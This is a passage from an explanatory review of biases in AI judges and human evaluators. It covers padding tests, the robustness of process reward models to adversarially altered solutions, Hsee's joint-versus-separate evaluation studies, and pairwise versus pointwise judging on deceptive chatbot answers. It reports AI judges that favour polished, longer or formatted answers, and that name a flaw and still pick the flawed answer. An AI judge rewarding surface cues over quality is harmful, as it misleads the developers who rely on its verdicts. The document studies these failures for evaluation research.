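This score correlated with legal experts' scores at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave each answer a single overall score. However, the experts' scores were also F2 scores, based on their own assessments of precision and recall, which favours a system that divides the task in the same way. Splitting alone doesn't explain the result, because RAGChecker, which also measures precision and recall by comparing claims, reached only 0.38. The system that reached 0.78 drew up specific requirements for each question and separated what an answer must contain from what is merely helpful.

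### A sentence of filler

Zhang also ran a small test of whether padding influenced the judges, adding the same sentence to every answer. The sentence described itself as stylistic filler that should not change the factual content. The table shows how many verdicts changed.

| Judge and questions | Answers | Splitting the answer | Holistic rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, ASQA | 50 | 1 | 2 |
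| GPT-4.1, ASQA | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Opus 4.6, TruthfulQA | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 6 | 7 |

On ASQA, the filler changed 2% to 6% of verdicts when the judge split the answer and 4% to 10% with the holistic rubric. On TruthfulQA, it changed more verdicts when the judge split the answer, and the totals for the two methods are almost equal. Some verdicts might also have changed if Zhang had repeated the same call. An experimenter would need about 750 separate answers for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 3% and 6%.

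The instructions also differed slightly. Zhang told the judge in all four designs to ignore verbosity, tone and writing style unless they changed the facts, but only the holistic rubric listed "robustness to style bias" as something to consider. This extra reminder could have hidden an advantage of splitting the answer, though the numbers are too small to tell.

A sentence whose wording identifies it as filler is also easier to discount than real padding, such as repeating a point in different words. The judge always saw the whole answer, so the experiment didn't test the effect of showing it isolated claims. In a system like Claimify, a program removes sentences without factual content before judging begins, so the effect of padding would depend on how well that program works.

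### Scoring reasoning step by step

Developers also use process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution, usually in mathematics. They use the scores to choose between solutions or to train other models. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model scores each step after reading the problem and all the steps so far, but not the later ones. The model therefore has more context than a judge that checks an isolated claim, but less than someone who reads the finished solution.

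Suppose a solution to *x*² = 9 first concludes that *x* = 3, then adds in the next step that *x* could also be −3. The model scores the first step without seeing the second, so it can't take the added answer into account. Someone reading the whole solution would see that the omission was temporary.

A high score doesn't always mean that a step is correct. To produce training data, developers often take an unfinished solution, have a model complete it several times and count how many attempts reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 succeed, the target score is 0.75. This estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so a step with an easily corrected mistake can still get a high score. The estimate is also noisy. With 16 attempts and a true success rate of 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.125.

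In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how two such models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, respond to changes in style and logic. They had GPT-4o alter existing solutions to mathematics problems. Some versions changed only the wording or length. Others paired the solution with an unrelated question or put a false assumption in its reasoning.

For the vast majority of solutions, rewording or changing the length moved the score by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

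The models were much less consistent about faults in logic. When the solution belonged to a different question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's often stayed almost the same. When the reasoning contained a false assumption, Qwen's score fell by a full point for some solutions but barely changed for many others. Skywork generally penalised false assumptions less.

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the models may mainly detect fluent, reasoning-like text instead of checking the logic. This part of their study is compatible with that idea but doesn't establish it. The rewritten solutions were presumably still fluent, so a model that rewarded fluency would also have given them stable scores. A better test would be to make a correct solution clumsy and see whether its score fell. Qwen's mistakes with unrelated questions could also come from its training to find the first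 wrong step, since the steps of a correct solution remain consistent with one another when someone changes the question.

The experiment also can't show whether scoring step by step caused these weaknesses, because it didn't include a judge that graded each solution as a whole. It didn't test a partial view for Skywork either, because Tiwari and colleagues used the score for the last step as the score for the solution, and the model had processed every step by then.

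## Answers judged alone or side by side

In pointwise judging, the evaluator sees one answer at a time; in pairwise judging, the evaluator sees two competing answers together. Experiments on people suggest that judging one thing at a time increases reliance on superficial features, but experiments on AI judges have found nearly the opposite.

### The dictionary with the torn cover

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine they were music students who wanted a used music dictionary. Some saw two dictionaries and named a price for each, while the others saw only one. *Read the Sequences*, a collection of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices.

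| How students judged | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both together | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is plainly a defect. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore based their price mostly on the cover. Those who saw both priced the one with twice as many entries higher.

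The reversal was highly significant, but the $4 gap between the dictionaries judged alone was not (p = 0.1). The effect was clearer in another of Hsee's experiments, in which students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had excellent university grades and had written 10 programs in the language the job required, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200 respectively.

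The hypothesis predicts that people who judge things one at a time will rely on whatever is easy to assess, which may or may not be a surface cue. A programmer's grades, for example, are easy to assess but not really a surface cue. In a handwritten essay, neatness is easy to assess without a comparison, while it is hard to know whether an argument is unusually good for a 16-year-old, so separate judgement should favour neatness. The prediction for length is less clear, because a reader may not know whether 600 words is a lot until they see that somebody else wrote 300.

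### Supplying a yardstick

Evaluators may not need a competing answer if they have another way to tell what is good. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One had clearer sound but held only 5 discs, and the other held 20. The measure of sound quality was "total harmonic distortion", which meant little to most students. Hsee told all of them that lower was better, and also told some the range for most players on the market.

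| What students knew about distortion | How they judged | Clearer sound, 5 discs | Poorer sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Alone | $222 | $177 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |

Knowing the range eliminated the reversal. Students who saw one player now valued sound quality about as much as those who saw both.

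Hsee and colleagues found something similar with a task closer to marking. They had 294 students rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given the applicant's score on an unfamiliar exam. Without information about the usual scores, students rated an applicant with 1,100 points at 5.1 and one with 1,400 at 5.8. When they knew these were the worst and best possible scores, they gave ratings of 3.0 and 8.3.

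Exam boards give examiners a standard for comparison when they train them on answers with agreed marks. Item-level marking may provide another, because an examiner who marks 300 answers to the same question can compare each with the others. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another can remember the earlier ones. Splitting scripts by question could therefore make the quality of an argument easier to assess and reduce reliance on neatness, though none of these experiments tested that.

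An AI judge that scores each answer in a separate call doesn't get this benefit. It can't see the previous 299 answers, so any standard for comparison has to come from its training or its instructions.

### Choosing employees by gender or by score

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested whether comparing candidates reduces reliance on gender. They had 554 people act as employers and choose someone who had already completed two rounds of a task, such as adding up numbers. The employers knew each candidate's gender and first-round score, and earned a dollar for every correct answer their choice had given in the second round. They could also reject the candidates on offer and take a random person from the pool, which had an average first-round score of 10.

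Some employers saw a single candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman, one with each score. The table shows how often employers in the arithmetic task chose each candidate when the woman had the higher score.

| How employers judged | Man who scored 9 | Woman who scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate alone | 65% | 44% |
| Both together | 3% | 57% |

The percentages in the two rows aren't directly comparable, because an employer choosing at random would pick a given candidate half the time when there was one and a third of the time when there were two. That difference is too small to explain the weaker man's fall to 3%, and it makes the woman's rise more impressive. Across the whole pool, gender did not predict performance in the second round.

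Employers seem to have used gender as a clue to something they didn't know. In a smaller experiment, Bohnet and colleagues told employers the second-round score, which determined their pay. In the arithmetic task, employers who saw one candidate then chose the man 35% of the time and the woman 41%. This fits the toy calculation of an evaluator's weights, in which a cue matters more when there is less other evidence.

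It fits Hsee's hypothesis less well, because employers who saw one candidate already knew the average score was 10 and so had some idea of how good a 9 was. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparing people may also encourage more careful reasoning, or that a woman who outscores a man gives employers a reason to doubt the stereotype.

The task also made comparison unusually helpful, because employers who saw two candidates could easily compare the relevant numbers, 9 and 10. A marker comparing two essays has no such number for the quality of the argument.

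### How well the effects replicate

Hsee (1998) found that people can value a smaller amount of something more than a larger amount when they judge the two separately. They valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but the preference reversed when they saw both together.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 people. In all three, people who judged the options separately valued the lesser one more, with effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations (originally 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97). The preference for the greater option when people judged both together was weaker than in Hsee's studies. In the two studies for which the paper reports this effect, it fell from 0.92 to 0.33 and from 0.37 to 0.09, which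 was not distinguishable from zero, although the old and new figures use slightly different measures. The evidence that separate judgement misleads people is therefore stronger than the evidence that comparison corrects them.

### What comparison can distort

Comparison has its own biases. Because of the contrast effect, a marker who reads a superb essay and then a good one may find the good one ordinary and give it 6 marks when it deserves 7. Contrast may even affect both items in a comparison. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments in which products people already considered better than average seemed less attractive side by side.

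Contrast harms marks more than choices. If it turns a 7 and a 6 into a 7½ and a 5½, the evaluator still picks the better essay, but the weaker one loses half a mark, which could lower its author's grade.

A teacher who marks everybody's question 1, then everybody's question 2, can make contrast effects worse by keeping the scripts in the same order. Suppose an answer loses half a mark when it follows a strong one and gains half a mark when it follows a weak one. A student who always comes after the best student in the class loses five marks over ten questions. If the teacher shuffles the scripts before each question, and the preceding answer is equally likely to be strong or weak, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the typical net effect is about a mark and a half.

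Comparison may also favour padding. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found that people tend to average the parts of something they judge alone but add them up when they compare it with something else. If a CV lists one job worth 9 points and another worth 5, the second job lowers the average from 9 to 7 but raises the sum from 9 to 14. If essay markers do the same, a mediocre extra paragraph would hurt an essay read alone but help it in a comparison.

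People who compare options can also exaggerate how much a difference in quantity matters. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a replication database, describes a 2021 study by Anvari and others in which people imagined selling different numbers of books. Those who compared the outcomes expected the difference between 80 and 160 sales to affect their happiness more than separate ratings suggested it would. The database lists the replication's results as mixed overall. A marker comparing a 300-word answer with a 600-word one could similarly give too much weight to the difference in length.

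### AI judges on deceptive and ordinary pairs

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared pointwise and pairwise judging on two sets of chatbot answers. One set had 319 deceptive pairs, in which the worse answer looked better but did not do what the user had asked. In one pair, the user wanted an example to illustrate artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner. The other surveyed uses of AI in cars, medicine and finance, which looked more thorough but wasn't what the user had requested.

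The other set had 1,131 human judgements of ordinary pairs, in which neither answer was designed to fool a judge. In pointwise judging, the AI judge scored each answer in a separate call, and the higher score won. The table shows how often the result matched the human verdict.

| Judge | Deceptive pairs, alone | Deceptive pairs, together | Ordinary pairs, alone | Ordinary pairs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
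| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 51.55% | 60.65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 61.72% | 67.20% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 54.64% | 67.90% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 52.29% | 69.41% |

All four judges did better on the deceptive pairs when they scored each answer alone, and better on the ordinary pairs when they saw both answers side by side. A fifth judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, did better on both sets when it scored answers alone.

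GPT-3.5 favoured the worse answers when it compared them side by side, since its verdicts were right 36% of the time and choosing at random would have been right half the time. Its improvement when scoring answers alone doesn't show that it became a good judge, because adding random noise to its verdicts would also move its accuracy towards 50%. Noise can't explain the improvement in GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy moved further from 50%, rising from 68% to 78%.

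The advantage of scoring answers alone was smaller in the stronger models. For GPT-4o it was 1.88 percentage points, or six pairs out of 319, which could easily be due to chance. These models are also old as of late 2026, and today's best judges may do equally well on such pairs with either method.

On the ordinary pairs, part of the difference comes from how the judges gave verdicts. Human raters and the pairwise judge could choose "tie", but the pointwise judge produced a tie only by giving both answers the same score. Jeong and colleagues therefore tested another 358 pairs without ties. They also made the scores finer by weighting each possible score by the probability the model gave it, so that a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 became 4.4. GPT-4o then scored 90.22% when judging answers alone and 93.85% when judging them side by side, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 17. The pairs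 were different, so the tie rule may not explain all of the change, but the 17-point gap probably exaggerates the benefit of comparison.

In the experiment on deceptive pairs, the judge gave a score in one condition and made a choice in the other, so the form of the response also changed. Hsee avoided this problem by asking everyone for a price.

### Noticing the flaw and choosing the answer anyway

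Jeong and colleagues read judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on the deceptive pairs. In 64, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chose that answer anyway. This suggests that the judges often had the evidence but gave it too little weight, whereas a judge that sees only isolated claims may not have the evidence at all.

But the explanations may leave out what drove the verdicts, as they did with the age labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Asking for an explanation also did little to help Jeong's judges, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 68% to 63%.

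Jeong and colleagues' solution, PREPAIR, combines the two methods. The judge writes an assessment of each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. In a final call, it sees both answers and both assessments and chooses the better answer.

They also tested a version in which the judge wrote the same two assessments while seeing both answers. Comparing the two versions is more informative than comparing scores with choices, because both versions end in a choice.

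| Method, deceptive pairs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 36.05% | 68.03% | 77.74% | 85.89% |
| Assessments written with both answers in view | 37.62% | 68.65% | 78.37% | 86.21% |
| Assessments written separately (PREPAIR) | 54.23% | 78.06% | 80.88% | 86.21% |

Writing two assessments made little difference when the judge could see both answers. Writing them separately helped the two weaker models a lot, so the benefit seems to have come from hiding the competing answer. GPT-4o got just one more pair right with either method than when it chose directly, and it did slightly better still when it scored each answer alone.

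On the ordinary pairs, PREPAIR matched direct choice for GPT-4o (69.50% against 69.41%) but was worse for GPT-4o mini (64.10% against 67.20%). PREPAIR adds little work when a developer compares many answers, because the judge can reuse its assessments. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 choices, and PREPAIR adds ten assessments.

### Judges disagree about length

Newer judges vary in their preference for long answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Soumik treated the two as equally good, so the correct verdict was a tie. The length score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The formatting score is the same calculation for pairs in which one answer has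 headings and bullet points and the other has identical content in plain prose.

| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A score of +0.44 means that Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it chose the shorter one. Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. With only 50 pairs, Claude's six-pair difference could be chance unless most of its other verdicts were ties. The evidence that Claude favored shorter answers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it favored longer answers less than Llama did.

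Some of the longer answers may also have been better, since expanding an answer can add something useful. But the judges that didn't favour length could still detect when part of an answer was missing. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

The preference for formatting is harder to defend as good judgement. Two people who read 30 of those pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

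A developer therefore can't correct for length by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores for long answers. That would improve Llama's verdicts but could make Claude's worse. Soumik's judges always saw two answers together, so the results don't show whether scoring each answer alone would weaken these preferences.

### Why people and AI judges seem to differ

The experiments on people and AI conflict less than they appear to, because seeing answers side by side makes every kind of difference easier to notice. Whether this helps depends on whether the differences that are hard to assess when each answer is judged alone reflect quality.

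| Experiment | What comparison makes clearer | Does it reflect quality? | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | Number of entries | Yes | Together |
| Choosing employees | Difference in scores | Yes | Together |
| Ordinary chatbot answers | Quality, and probably length and polish | Mostly | Together, for most judges |
| Deceptive chatbot answers | The same features | Quality does, but length and polish point the wrong way | Alone |

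The entries for chatbot answers are partly inferred, since Jeong and colleagues did not vary length or polish separately. But a hypothetical example shows how one judge could produce both of their results. Suppose that when the judge scores answers alone, the gap between its scores is 0.5 times the difference in quality plus 0.2 times the difference in polish. When it sees the answers together, both differences stand out more, and the multipliers rise to 1 and 0.8.

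In a deceptive pair, the better answer might be 2 points ahead on quality and 3 points behind on polish. It wins by 0.4 when each answer is scored alone (0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3) but loses by 0.4 when the two are compared side by side (1 × 2 − 0.8 × 3).

In an ordinary pair, the better answer might be 2 points ahead on quality and 1 point ahead on polish. It wins by 1.2 when the judge scores each answer alone and by 2.8 when the judge compares them side by side, and a random error is less likely to erase the larger margin. The judge is therefore more accurate on ordinary pairs when it compares answers, even though polish affects its judgment four times as much. Measuring accuracy on these pairs would not reveal that the judge relies more on a surface cue.

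Which method is more accurate depends on how common deceptive pairs are. Scoring each answer alone raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 10.0 points on the deceptive pairs and lowered it by 4.2 on the pairs without ties. If those figures held elsewhere, scoring each answer alone would be more accurate only when at least 30% of pairs were deceptive. For GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose by 1.9 points and fell by 3.6, the threshold would be about 66%.
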